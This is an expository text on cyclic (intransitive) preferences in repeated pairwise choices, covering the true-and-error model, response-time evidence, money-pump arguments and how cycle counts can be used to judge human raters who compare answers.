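Regenwetter and colleagues found few violations and point out that allowing for errors would only have reduced that number. The second example is a more serious problem for them because opposite cycles can cancel out and leave no violation to find. In a starker case from Birnbaum's 2011 article, someone who holds one cycle 66% of the time and its reverse 34% of the time is never transitive, yet has almost the same choice proportions as Jim's adviser, who is always transitive.

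Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect about 77% of alternatives to the mixture model. But they drew those alternatives from outside the region that mixtures allow, so the figure does not apply to cyclic preferences that cancel out.

This can happen with real people. In Birnbaum's experiment with 30 sessions, one participant satisfied the triangle inequality on all four sets of gambles, with sums between 1.52 and 1.78. But in the last eight sessions, this person chose the same cycle every time, on all four sets. The sums didn't reveal the cycle because they were based on averages that included the earlier sessions.

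Birnbaum addresses this by looking at which choices a person makes together within a short period, before their preferences have had time to change. If Jim had recorded his adviser's choices on all three pairs each day, he would have found three rankings and no cycles, whereas the person with two opposite cycles would have produced a cycle every day.

### Do preferences really drift?

The statistical test that Regenwetter and colleagues used also assumes that repeated choices are independent, as if the person drew a new order at random before every comparison. Birnbaum checked this assumption in the Illinois data from Regenwetter and colleagues by comparing each participant's 20 rounds of choices. For 15 of the 18 participants, rounds close together in time were more alike than rounds far apart, which suggests that their preferences changed gradually.

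Other experiments found larger changes. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) reports that 18 of 136 people reversed all 20 of their choices between two blocks of trials. If the choices were independent, the chance of this for any two blocks would be less than one in a million. A change in the person's order of preference explains it much better.

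Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, a group that included Regenwetter, defended the original analysis on several grounds:

- They applied an existing test of independence, which counts how often a person switches between one presentation of a pair and the next. It rejected independence in only 17 of 540 cases, about 3%.
- Birnbaum's tests gave inconsistent results. The experiment had interleaved the three sets of gambles, so a drift in preferences should have affected all of them, but no participant failed in all three.
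- Removing the first four choices on each pair, in case people were still warming up, left the results almost unchanged.
- The triangle inequality itself doesn't require stable preferences. If a person's probabilities satisfy it at every moment, their average over the session does too.

The last point is correct, and it answers the objection that drift alone would make the mixture model fail. It doesn't help with cycles that cancel out, and Birnbaum notes that Cha and colleagues conceded that their method misclassifies these cases.

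Their evidence against drift is less convincing. Counting switches on one pair at a time can't show whether choices on different pairs change together, as they would if the whole order changed. Although no participant failed Birnbaum's test for gradual change in all three sets, five of the 18 failed it in each set, when we would expect about one by chance. Cha and colleagues also questioned the test's accuracy, but in their own simulations its false alarm rate was 4% to 6% instead of the intended 5%, an error far too small to explain five failures. The preferences of at least some participants therefore probably drifted.

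Birnbaum's remedy is difficult to apply in practice, though, because ten pairs can produce 1,024 different patterns of choices, and 20 rounds are too few to estimate how common each pattern is. In reply to Birnbaum's first criticism, Regenwetter and colleagues said that analysing patterns would require more data.

### Criteria that take turns

A rater who judges by accuracy in one hour and by tone in the next can produce a cycle without being careless. Each choice matches what the rater preferred at the time, and if one answer is better on both criteria, the rater will pick it in either hour. The cycle is not stable, because the rater would produce a ranking if they made the same three comparisons within one hour.

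Under the threshold rule, the criterion depends on the pair. If the difference in accuracy is small, the rater also considers clarity, and will do so again next week. In a mixture, the criterion depends on when the rater sees the pair. Both raters use several criteria and might give the same explanation for a particular choice, such as "this one had the better tone".

The order of the work therefore affects how many cycles a mixture produces. A rater whose criterion changes once an hour will rarely produce a cycle if the project presents the three pairs in a triple close together, but may produce many if it spreads the pairs across a week. Recording the time of each comparison would let a developer check whether the cycles mostly involve choices made far apart in time. A rater who clicks at random should produce cycles just as often among choices made within a few minutes.

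## Repeating comparisons to separate error from a stable cycle

If a rater judges the same pair twice within a few minutes and gives different answers, the rater's preference probably hasn't changed, so one of the answers is likely to be an error. We can use these reversals to estimate the error rate, and then calculate how many cycles errors alone would produce. The true-and-error model uses this idea to test whether a rater has stable cycles, without assuming that people are transitive or that all pairs are equally hard.

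### One pair, shown twice

Suppose a rater compares X and Y twice in each of many short sessions. In any one session the rater truly prefers X with probability *p*, and otherwise prefers Y. Each recorded choice is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The possible results are:

$$\begin{aligned} P(\text{X both times}) &= p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2 \\ P(\text{X then Y}) &= P(\text{Y then X}) = e(1-e) \\ P(\text{Y both times}) &= pe^2 + (1-p)(1-e)^2 \end{aligned}$$

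A reversal happens when exactly one of the two choices is wrong, so its probability is 2*e*(1 − *e*), whatever the value of *p*. Birnbaum gives the example of 18% reversals, which imply *e* = 0.1. (An error rate of 0.9 would also solve the equation, but the model assumes that people are right more often than wrong.)

Once we know *e*, we can find *p* from how often the rater chose X. Consider two raters who both chose X 74% of the time:

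| | Reversals within a session | Error rate | Truly prefers X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 18% | 10% | 80% of the time |
| Second rater | 38% | 26% | always |

The first rater's preference changes between sessions, while the second has a fixed preference and makes more errors. Their choice proportions are identical, so only the reversals distinguish them.

A rater who reverses half the time has an error rate of 50%, so their choices contain no information about *p*. They may be clicking at random, or they may find X and Y exactly equal. The model measures error without identifying its cause, so we still need to compare easy and hard pairs to separate carelessness from close calls.

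The model also predicts that switches from X to Y and from Y to X are equally common. If they aren't, something other than independent error must have happened between the two showings.

### Three pairs, shown twice

To look for cycles, we need the pairs XY, YZ and ZX. We write 1 if the rater prefers the first item in a pair and 2 if the rater prefers the second. The rater's true preferences can form eight patterns. Pattern 111 is the cycle X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X, and 222 is its reverse. The other six patterns are the six possible rankings.

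The model has ten unknowns, which are an error rate for each pair and the probabilities of seven of the eight patterns (the eighth is the remainder). If the rater sees each pair only once, the frequencies of the eight response patterns give just seven independent numbers. *Risky Decision Making* (Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues, 2016) explains that many different solutions would then fit the data. Showing each pair twice gives 8 × 8 = 64 response patterns and 63 independent numbers, which is more than enough.

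Each response pattern has its own equation. For example, the probability of recording the cycle 111 both times is

$$p_{111}(1-e_1)^2(1-e_2)^2(1-e_3)^2 + p_{112}(1-e_1)^2(1-e_2)^2e_3^2 + \dots$$

with one term for each true pattern. In the first term, the rater holds the cycle and makes no errors in six choices. In the second, the rater's true order is X, Y, Z, and the rater gets the third pair wrong twice.

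A computer finds the error rates and pattern probabilities that make the observed responses most likely. One test is whether the model fits at all, with 53 degrees of freedom left after estimating these parameters. The other is whether setting the probabilities of the two cycles, 111 and 222, to zero makes the fit significantly worse. If it does, transitive preferences with independent errors can't explain the data, even if the preferences vary between sessions. Opposite cycles have separate probabilities in this model, so they can't cancel out as they can in the triangle inequalities.

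Researchers can apply the model to a group, with each person judging every pair twice, or to one person over many sessions. In a group, *p*<sub>111</sub> is the share of people who hold the cycle, while for one person it is the share of the time that the person holds it. Only the single-person version can identify a particular rater whose preferences cycle.

### How much a repeated cycle proves

Few projects can ask a rater to judge every pair dozens of times, but if we know the error rate, even one or two cycles tell us something. Suppose it is 10% on every pair, and a rater records X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Compare two explanations:

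- The rater's preferences form this cycle, and all three choices were correct. The probability of recording it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.
- The rater's true order is X, Y, Z, and the choice between X and Z was an error. The probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.

A recorded cycle is 9 times more likely if the rater's preferences form a stable cycle than if the cycle comes from error. If the rater judges the same pairs again and records the same cycle, the two results together are 81 times more likely if the cycle is stable.

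The probability that a recorded cycle is real depends on how common real cycles are. If 30 of 1,000 raters (3%) truly hold the cycle and the rest have the order X, Y, Z, about 22 of the 30 will record the cycle on the first attempt, and about 79 of the other 970 will record it by mistake. Only about 22% of the recorded cycles are therefore real. About 16 of the 30 and 6 of the 970 will record the cycle on both the first and second attempts, so about 71% of the cycles recorded twice are real. For cycles recorded three times in a row, the figure is 96%.

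The result depends heavily on the error rate:

| Error rate | Likelihood ratio for each appearance | Real, after one | Real, after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 37% | 92% |
| 10% | 9 | 22% | 71% |
| 20% | 4 | 11% | 33% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 7% | 14% |
| 50% | 1 | 3% | 3% |

If the pairs have different error rates, only the rate on the pair where the cycle and the ranking disagree matters. Suppose that pair is X and Z, and the choice is so close that the rater gets it wrong 40% of the time. Each repetition is then only 1.5 times as likely to show the cycle if the cycle is real as if the ranking is, however reliable the rater is on the other two pairs.

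The example is cautious in assuming that every transitive rater's order is one error away from the cycle, since three of the six possible orders are two errors away. If the transitive raters were spread evenly over all six orders, the probabilities at a 10% error rate would rise from 22% to 33% and from 71% to 83%.

A rater who judges many triples will repeat some cycles by chance. With a fixed order and a 10% error rate, about 0.7% of triples will produce the same cycle twice, so six or seven repeated cycles among 1,000 triples would not be surprising.

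### Cycles that came back

Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 triples of lotteries, including one control triple that they didn't expect to produce many cycles. Each lottery had three equally likely prizes. The fourth triple was:

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 |

X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the option more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle like the one described earlier for similar gambles.

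The students judged every pair, ranked the three lotteries in each triple, did an unrelated task, and then judged every pair again. Excluding the control, 26.5% of their triples were cycles. Coin flips would produce 25%, so that figure alone is weak evidence that the cycles were more than error.

The repeats are more informative. The 100 students judged ten triples twice, giving 1,000 chances to record the same cycle both times. This happened 117 times, compared with about 31 expected from random choices. The students also reversed 32% of their choices. If they all had transitive preferences and each student was equally likely to err on every pair, the cycle rate should be 16%, half the reversal rate (*e*(1 − *e*) compared with 2*e*(1 − *e*)).

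The more consistent students produced more cycles. The 51 who switched least between rounds averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, and the other 49 averaged 4.6. If errors had caused most of the cycles, we would expect the less consistent students to have produced more.

The students' rankings are also evidence against a mixture of transitive orders, in which Y can't be the best of the three more often than it beats Z. In the fourth triple, students ranked Y first 48.5% of the time but chose it over Z only 35.5% of the time. This evidence is weaker than the repeated cycles, because people may judge lotteries differently when they see all three together.

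Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, estimated how many students truly held each pattern. Most cycles ran opposite to the direction that picking the likelier winner would produce. Averaged over the triples, about 18% of students held this reverse cycle. Regret theory predicts this direction because it assumes that people would regret missing the bigger prize, which makes large differences between prizes count disproportionately.

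How many triples show good evidence of cycles depends on the standard used. Birnbaum called the evidence for the reverse cycle convincing in three triples, where the estimated shares were 34%, 38% and 51%. Eight of the 11 triples failed the test of transitivity at the 1% level, although Birnbaum's later summary counts only four as having significant rates of cycles.

The highest estimate, 51%, comes from the fourth triple, where the model fits badly. On that triple, 33 students recorded the reverse cycle in the first round and something else in the second, while only 13 did the opposite. Under the model, these numbers should be about equal. Perhaps having to rank the lotteries led some students to abandon the cycle. The model did fit the other two triples with convincing evidence of real cycles, so the case for such cycles doesn't depend on the fourth. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences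 or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original findings, and that he and Pogrebna had not committed to a direction.

### Do a few people cycle always, or many people sometimes?

Birnbaum couldn't answer this from the group results, so he ran the 22-person experiment described earlier, using four of the same triples and showing every pair twice in each of the 30 sessions. People reversed 13.5% of their choices within a session, which implies an error rate of about 7%. Between sessions they reversed 18.1%, as we would expect if some of their preferences had changed.

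About 14% of the true patterns were cycles. Of the seven people with significant evidence of cycles, three held the likelier-winner cycle on 34% to 95% of occasions, and four held the reverse cycle on 8% to 33%. Only one person's choices were consistent with picking the likelier winner throughout.

One of the seven is a particularly clear case of a stable cycle. For two of the triples, this person recorded the likelier-winner cycle on 110 of 120 occasions. For the other two, they recorded one ranking on 113 of 120. Neither errors nor preferences that drift over time can plausibly explain such regular choices, but a rule that produces cycles only for certain items could.

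For one triple, the person with an estimate of just 8% recorded the reverse cycle on 19 of the last 24 occasions. Like those of the participant described earlier, this person's choices satisfied the triangle inequality.

In 2023 Birnbaum published a shorter experiment in which 260 students judged the same four triples in two sessions. He analysed 40 students separately because their answers were inconsistent within a session. For the other 220, he estimated that only about 3% of true patterns were cycles, roughly 1% in the likelier-winner direction and 2% in reverse. A version of the model that lets the chance of wrongly choosing X differ from the chance of wrongly choosing Y gave the same estimate.

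The 40 inconsistent students had estimated error rates of 37% to 39%, but almost no true cycles. With errors that frequent, nearly a quarter of their recorded triples should be cycles even if every student had a fixed ranking. That is close to the share in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, but the explanation is very different.

It isn't clear why the estimates for true cycles fell to 3%. In the 30-session experiment, some people began to cycle only after many sessions, so two sessions may have been too few. But Butler and Pogrebna's experiment was also short and produced the most cycles. The new experiment also included extra choices with an obviously better option, which may have changed how students approached the rest. The 3% figure isn't a general estimate of how often raters' preferences cycle, because these lotteries were chosen to produce cycles.

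### When a repeated answer is not independent evidence

The true-and-error model assumes that preferences stay the same within a session and that errors are independent. If a preference changes halfway through, the model counts the change as an error and overestimates the error rate.

Memory causes the opposite problem. Suppose a rater has a 10% error rate but remembers and repeats half of the earlier answers. Reversals fall from 18% to 9%, and the estimated error rate falls to less than 5%. Cycles that began as errors then look more likely to be real. If a rater copies all three answers from the first round, the second cycle adds no evidence, and the probability in the earlier example should stay at 22% instead of rising to 71%. The model can't detect copying from a single pair, because copying reduces both kinds of switch equally.

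To make it harder for participants to copy their earlier answers, Birnbaum and colleagues put at least three unrelated problems between any two test pairs. They also swapped the positions of the options, so participants had to press the opposite button to give the same answer. Swapping exposes anyone who always presses the same button. Distinctive chatbot answers are probably easier to remember than gambles, so they may need longer gaps. However, longer gaps give preferences more time to change.

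Inattention can also make errors cluster. Suppose a rater with a fixed ranking pays full attention in 80% of sessions and clicks at random in the rest. The rater reverses 10% of choices overall, but fitting the model would give a steady error rate of about 5%. At that rate, repeated cycles should occur in about 0.2% of triples, but the random sessions produce them in about 0.6%. An analyst who assumed steady errors could mistake the excess for occasional true cycles.

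Some inattention does not make a rater reverse their choices when comparisons are repeated. If a rater skims a long answer and misses the same mistake each time, the model counts the resulting choice as a true preference. A cycle that depends on that choice will recur whenever the rater skims in the same way, even if careful reading would remove it.

The test of fit can catch some of these problems. Three of the 22 people in Birnbaum's experiment failed it at the 1% level, more than we would expect by chance. In his simulations where preferences changed within sessions or errors weren't independent, the test of fit rejected the model, but the test of transitivity still gave the right answer. It might not do so for every pattern of memory or inattention.

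### What response times add

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses the time people take to choose as a second kind of evidence. Slower choices are more often errors, as we saw with the Colorado students, so if a cycle comes from errors, at least one of its choices should tend to be slow. A cycle made entirely of fast choices is harder to attribute to error.

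They first tried a rough version of this idea on two existing experiments with gambles, looking for cycles in people's majority choices. They called a choice fast if the person's average time on that pair was below the person's median. Every choice was fast in 54% of the cycles in one experiment, which had 60 people, and in 90% of the cycles in the other, which had 30.

Their main method is stricter. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that a person chooses *x* over *y*, and let *F*<sub>*xy*</sub>(*t*) be the share of those choices made within time *t*. They prove that the data reveal a preference for *x*, however the errors are distributed around the person's average strength of preference, if

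$$p(x,y)\,F_{xy}(t) \ge p(y,x)\,F_{yx}(t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one *t*. To see what this means, sort all of a person's choices on a pair from fastest to slowest and keep a running count. The condition holds if *x* never falls behind *y*. If the choices of *y* are mostly slow, they are probably the errors.

Two participants in the smaller experiment show how this works. Both judged each pair of gambles 20 times, and both had majority choices that formed a cycle:

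| Participant | Majorities around the cycle | Pairs that met the condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 55%, 80%, 60% | first two | inconclusive |
| 27 | 65%, 90%, 60% | all three | revealed cycle |

The final majority was 60% for both people, so the choices alone couldn't distinguish them on that pair. Given participant 26's response times, the majority choice could still have been the error.

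In the larger experiment, half of the participants had revealed cycles in at least 20% of the cases where the method could establish every preference needed. The corresponding figure in the smaller experiment was 9%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence that some preferences are cyclic.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the theorem is about exact probabilities and the experiments provide only samples. Suppose someone clicks at random 20 times on each pair. In about 35% of pairs, one option will never fall behind in the running count. All three pairs in a triple will meet this condition about 4% of the time, and a quarter of those triples will look like revealed cycles. Random clicking can't explain most of the data, since the method established a preference in 57% of cases in one experiment and 77% in the other. But chance could have produced some of the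 cycles.

The method also assumes that raters choose faster when their preference is stronger, which isn't true of a rater who clicks through without reading. Repeating the comparisons would identify such a rater, because about half of the answers would reverse.

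## Whether a cycle that follows a rule is a mistake

A rater who applies a threshold rule without error can record the same cycle every week. Many economists and philosophers would still call that cycle an error, because they think rational preferences must be transitive. Some argue that cyclic preferences would cost a person money, and others argue that the meaning of "better" rules out cycles.

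### The money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. But an associate professorship at $5,500 seems better still, because it has more prestige for only slightly less pay, and the full professorship seems better than the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the academic has the original contract back and has lost $60. The dean can then offer the same swaps again.

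Someone with cyclic preferences can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, which seems irrational. This argument against cycles only works if people will pay to act on their preferences, can't avoid this loss by looking ahead, and don't change their minds along the way.

Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another does so by some margin, and would therefore give up at least a little of something they care about, not necessarily money, to get it. Without this assumption, the academic could escape by preferring each contract to the last but never by enough to pay for it.

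Looking ahead is a better defence. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, consider someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who starts with A. A trader will offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B plus a small fee. Someone who knows this in advance can work backwards. They would accept the last offer, so taking B at the second offer means ending up with A minus the fee. They prefer C to that, so they will stop at C, having made one free swap for something they prefer to A.

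The trader can defeat this strategy by changing the offers. Each offer now comes only if the person has refused the one before:

| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a small fee to keep A | A minus the fee | They will take B at offer 2 | Accept |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | They will take C at offer 3 | Accept |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | Accept |

A person who reasons backwards from the third offer pays at the first, even though refusing all three would have left them with A for free. If they would always pay one cent more for the item they prefer, a longer series of offers can take over a million dollars from them.

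The person could still resolve to refuse every offer and remember that resolution when the offers come. The argument assumes that people consider only the options still open to them, a premise that *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to. But to keep the resolution, the person must turn down C at the third offer, even though they prefer C to A and no further trades would follow.

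Other critics question the link between losing money and being irrational. *On Money Pumps* (2001) proves that behaviour can violate every standard consistency condition and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, points out that people may be able to avoid exploitation without fixing whatever is irrational about their preferences. Gustafsson would agree that the payment isn't the mistake, because paying at the first offer is reasonable given the person's preferences. He takes this as evidence that the preferences themselves are at fault.

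The argument also requires preferences to stay fixed. The adviser described earlier prefers whichever meeting place is closest to that day's classroom. On Monday she would pay a little to move a meeting from the coffee shop to the alumni centre, and on Wednesday she would pay to move the next one back. She has paid twice to return to the original arrangement, but each payment shortened her walk. Losing money by trading in a circle therefore doesn't prove that someone's preferences were ever cyclic.

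### What a money pump shows about a rater

According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, preferences that would lead to a pointless payment in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on the luck of never meeting an exploiter. The argument therefore applies even to a rater, who trades nothing and will probably never meet anyone like the dean. But Gustafsson makes clear that he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, so even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't establish whether a rater's comparisons are useful to a developer.

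The argument's first premise also may not apply to raters. A rater who judges answer A better than answer B usually won't keep either one, and may not be willing to pay a cent to have A instead of B.

Tversky describes a problem that is closer to a rater's work. Suppose a college chooses one of three applicants by having a judge compare two of them, then compare the winner with the third. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the applicant who joins last always wins. Starting with A against B leaves A to face C, and C wins. Starting with B against C leaves B to face A, and A wins. This is a bad way to choose a student. The college could have the judge compare every pair instead, but would then find that no applicant beats both of the others.

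### Whether "better" can go in a circle

The argument from meaning applies directly to raters because it is about judgements, not trades. If one person is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, the first must be taller than the third. Anyone who denies this has measured wrongly or misunderstood the word "taller". The philosopher John Broome holds that "better than" works the same way. On this view, if a rater's reports about which answer is better overall form a cycle, at least one of them must be false.

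Unlike comparisons of height, some comparisons can form cycles. One chess player can regularly beat a second, who beats a third, who beats the first, because winning depends on how two styles of play interact. Some philosophers think "better" can form cycles too, since the considerations that matter may depend on which two things are being compared.

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have defended this position with long sequences of cases. For example, two years of severe pain seem worse than one year of pain that is very slightly more intense. If we keep doubling the duration and slightly reducing the intensity, each step seems to make things worse, until we reach an immensely long period of barely noticeable discomfort. Yet many people would say that the original year of severe pain is worse than that. These judgements resemble a threshold rule, because duration decides the comparison unless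 the intensities are far apart, in which case intensity does. Defenders of transitivity can reply that one of the judgements must be wrong, and that people are bad at imagining immense lengths of time.

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. His argument depends on the weight of a difference in value not being proportional to its size, much as with the rater described earlier who squares each difference. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, thinks that whether a model should include transitivity depends on the model's purpose, and rejects the idea that one true theory of rationality could settle the matter.

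A project's developers can avoid the philosophical dispute by defining the better answer as, for example, the one with fewer factual errors. Each answer has its own number of errors, so a cycle must contain a mistake. The dispute still applies if they ask raters which answer is better overall without defining "better."

Even if the items have a true order, a cycle doesn't show that the rater did worse than someone with a consistent ranking. A rater whose choices among three items form a cycle gets one or two of the three comparisons right, whatever the true order is. A rater with a consistent ranking could get all three wrong.

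The cycle also doesn't show which choice to correct. *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) considers a person who accepts transitivity, believes that some options really are better than others, and discovers a cycle in their own preferences. It is reasonable to expect this person's corrections to reflect their beliefs about which options are better. A rater in this position would have to look at the answers again.

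### When ignoring small differences makes sense

Tversky called transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, but doubted that people who violate it by using a threshold rule are necessarily irrational. He wrote that the rule is particularly appealing when the main criterion is hard to judge or the information about it is unreliable.

Suppose the employer who ignores small gaps in IQ scores knows nothing else about the candidates' intelligence, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of three points. A candidate who scores two points higher than another has about a 68% chance of being the more intelligent. With a six-point lead, the chance is 92%. It's sensible to let a big difference in experience outweigh a two-point lead.

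But unreliable scores don't by themselves justify a rule that produces cycles. The employer could move every score the same fraction of the way towards the average, add points for experience, and hire the candidate with the highest total. If abilities and errors both follow a normal distribution, this is the right way to correct for unreliable scores, and a threshold rule only approximates it. This method can't produce a cycle because each candidate has one total.

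The threshold rule has the advantage of taking less work. Tversky argued that, given the effort and errors involved in evaluating complicated options, comparing them one criterion at a time may be better than scoring each one separately, even if it sometimes leads to cycles. People who use such shortcuts implicitly assume that "the world is not designed to take advantage" of them. However, both his experiments and money pumps are designed to exploit these shortcuts.

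A shortcut can also work against the person using it in ordinary life. Tversky describes a man who sets out to buy the simplest version of a compact car for $2,089. Power steering raises the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible difference. A radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 also seem reasonable, and after several more such decisions the price is $2,593. The buyer realises that he would rather have the simplest car than pay $504 for all the extras.

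### When the pair itself carries information

A careful person can also choose in a cycle because each pair reveals something about the options in it. Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996), in *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences*, give the example of a woman who eats at a different restaurant on each of three nights in a strange city:

| Night | Menu | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salmon, steak | Salmon |
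| 2 | Frog legs, salmon | Frog legs |
| 3 | Frog legs, steak | Steak |

She likes a good steak best, then frog legs, then salmon, and a bad steak least, and this ranking has no cycle. She takes frog legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen, so she expects the steak to be good on the third night but not on the first. Her choices form a cycle if an observer records both steaks as the same option.

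Kirchsteiger and Puppe prove that such a cycle is possible no matter how slightly the menu affects a person's beliefs. Their proof covers any fixed rule that picks an option whenever the person is certain it is better. It shows that some set of beliefs will produce a cycle, but they don't estimate how often people hold such beliefs.

Something similar can happen to a rater. An answer about replacing a boiler may seem complete in one comparison and incomplete in the next, where the other answer recommends a carbon monoxide alarm. The developer's records list the same answer both times, but the rater now knows what it left out.

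Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie tested this idea in 2015. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, describe the experiment, in which people chose between sound systems with three made-up attributes:

| System | Harmonic range (mill) | Sound depth (sones) | Acoustic power (phons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 17 | 3.4 |
| B | 26 | 12 | 2.0 |
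| C | 16 | 29 | 1.4 |

Nobody can know whether 17 sones is a lot. The only evidence is the other system on offer, so someone choosing between A and B will reasonably infer that A is good on depth and power and B is good on range. If the three attributes seem about equally important, A is the better choice. By the same reasoning, B is the better choice when paired with C, and C is the better choice when paired with A.

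Each pair leads to a different transitive order of all three systems. The pair A and B leads to C, A, B, because C's depth of 29 looks exceptional next to 17 and 12. The other two pairs lead to A, B, C and to B, C, A. The prediction depends on people forgetting the values they have already seen, since anyone who remembered them all could settle on a single order.

One third of the participants significantly violated the triangle inequality in their choices among these systems. In a second task, where some of the values were missing, more than half did. Participants could also have produced the result for the table above without inferring anything, just by counting which system had more of the higher numbers.

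Unlike Jim's adviser, whose order of preference depends on the day, these people have an order that depends on the pair they are comparing, so they repeat the cycle whenever they see the same pairs again. A test that repeats comparisons would count this as a stable cycle, even though every choice came from a transitive order and a reasonable inference.

The design depended on made-up attributes, but most raters already know what a clear answer looks like, so the effect is more likely when they judge answers on an unfamiliar subject. McKenzie and colleagues suggest giving people the missing information directly, such as the average score on a test they haven't heard of. Showing raters a range of typical answers before they begin would serve the same purpose.

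### What Tversky's students said

Tversky interviewed the students after both experiments. One student from the gambling experiment explained that he took the bigger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, because their chances of winning differed only slightly, but took the better chance when the gambles were far apart. This describes the threshold rule, and it matched his choices well. When asked whether choosing this way might lead to cycles, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

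None of the 15 students who completed the college applicant experiment had realised that their preferences were cyclic. A few emphatically denied that they could be and asked to see the record. When one of them saw it, he said "I must have made a mistake somewhere." Tversky then explained the threshold rule, and the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices" and thought he had probably used it before.

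Most of the students also said that people's preferences are and should be transitive. Both this principle and the threshold rule seemed right to them, and they hadn't noticed that the two conflict. Tversky cites MacCrimmon's 1965 study of business executives as evidence that people who see their own cycles tend to change their choices to remove them.

The student could say only that he had made a mistake "somewhere", which is weak evidence that the cycles were errors. Someone who had pressed the wrong button should be able to point to the choice they regret. He may also have felt some pressure to call it a mistake. Tversky noted that undergraduates see transitivity as a principle of logic, and so are unlikely to admit to violating it consistently.

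### Attention and the choice of rule

Calling a cycle a mistake can mean that the rater wasn't paying attention or that the rater used a bad rule. Repeated comparisons and pairs with an obvious answer can help us check the rater's attention. To judge the rule, we need to know what the comparisons are for.

A rater can be attentive and still use a bad rule, like the people in Birnbaum's experiment who consistently took a guaranteed $8 over a gamble that would pay at least that much. A rater can also apply a good rule carelessly.

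Judging each pair carefully doesn't guarantee a sensible overall result. Saari (2021), in *Seeking consistency with paired comparisons*, gives the example of a company choosing a city for a new plant. On taxes and available land, Boston beats Chicago and Chicago beats Atlanta, but the company compares Atlanta with Boston on ease of parking, and Atlanta wins. Each comparison may be excellent by its own standard, but the fault is in using different standards for different pairs.

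In a rating project, the instructions partly determine the standard, so the same stable cycle can mean different things:

| Instruction to the rater | What a stable cycle suggests |
|---|---|
| Choose the more accurate answer, or the clearer one if they are about equally accurate | The rater may have followed the instruction exactly |
| Score each answer out of ten, then choose the higher score | The rater didn't follow the instruction, or scored the same answer differently in different pairs |
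| Choose the answer you prefer | The rater may prefer different answers for different reasons, which the instruction allows |

Under the first instruction, the developer is responsible for the cycle. "About equally accurate" isn't transitive, so a rater who follows the instruction can produce a cycle. Tversky's instructions for judging the college applicants were similar to this one.

A developer who wants accuracy to come first without cycles can have raters give each answer an accuracy grade before comparing. Raters then choose the answer with the higher grade and use clarity only when the grades are equal. In the earlier threshold example, answers A, B and C score 2, 3 and 4 for accuracy and 6, 4 and 2 for clarity. If scores of 1 and 2 make up one grade and 3 and 4 the next, B and C share a grade and B wins on clarity. A has a lower grade and loses to both, so the order is B, C, A, with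 no cycle.

This solution is somewhat arbitrary. A and B are one point apart, as are B and C, but accuracy decides between A and B only because a grade boundary happens to fall between them. Moving the boundary up by one point would put A and B in the same grade and change the order to C, A, B. The grades make the rater consistent, but they don't show that B is the best answer.

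## Using cycle counts to judge a rater

Online projects often pay strangers to make comparisons, and some of them click through without looking. One remedy is to pay only for consistent answers. Chen, Chang and colleagues describe a platform that did this for audio and video quality in *Quadrant of Euphoria*. Participants heard or watched one version of a clip, held down the space bar to switch to another, and chose the better one. A run ended when they had compared every pair, and the online participants were paid only if their transitivity satisfaction rate was at least 0.8.

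Chen and colleagues reasoned that answering randomly is faster than answering honestly, so careless people can earn more per hour and have a motive to do many runs. Collecting more data won't fix this if many people are careless. An attentive person should exceed 0.8 "without difficulty". The platform shuffled the pairs and the two positions of the space bar, so no pattern of key presses could produce consistent choices. The researchers announced the rule in advance and received no complaints.

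About 60% to 70% of runs usually passed. Part-time workers in a laboratory passed more often than online participants in every study except one, but they used 86% of the budget and produced only 43% of the judgements. After Chen and colleagues removed the failed runs, the quality scores from the laboratory and the two online groups generally agreed.

### How strict the cut-off is

Chen and colleagues define the rate as the number of triples that satisfy transitivity, divided by the number "where transitivity may apply". If that means the share of triples without a cycle, a threshold of 0.8 is very lenient. With five items, it allows two cycles, and 480 of the 1,024 possible sets of choices pass. With six, it allows four cycles, and 13,040 of 32,768 pass. Someone choosing by coin flip would therefore be paid for 47% of runs with five items and 40% with six. If a rater is equally likely to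 err on every pair, a rate of 0.8 corresponds to errors on about 28% of pairs.

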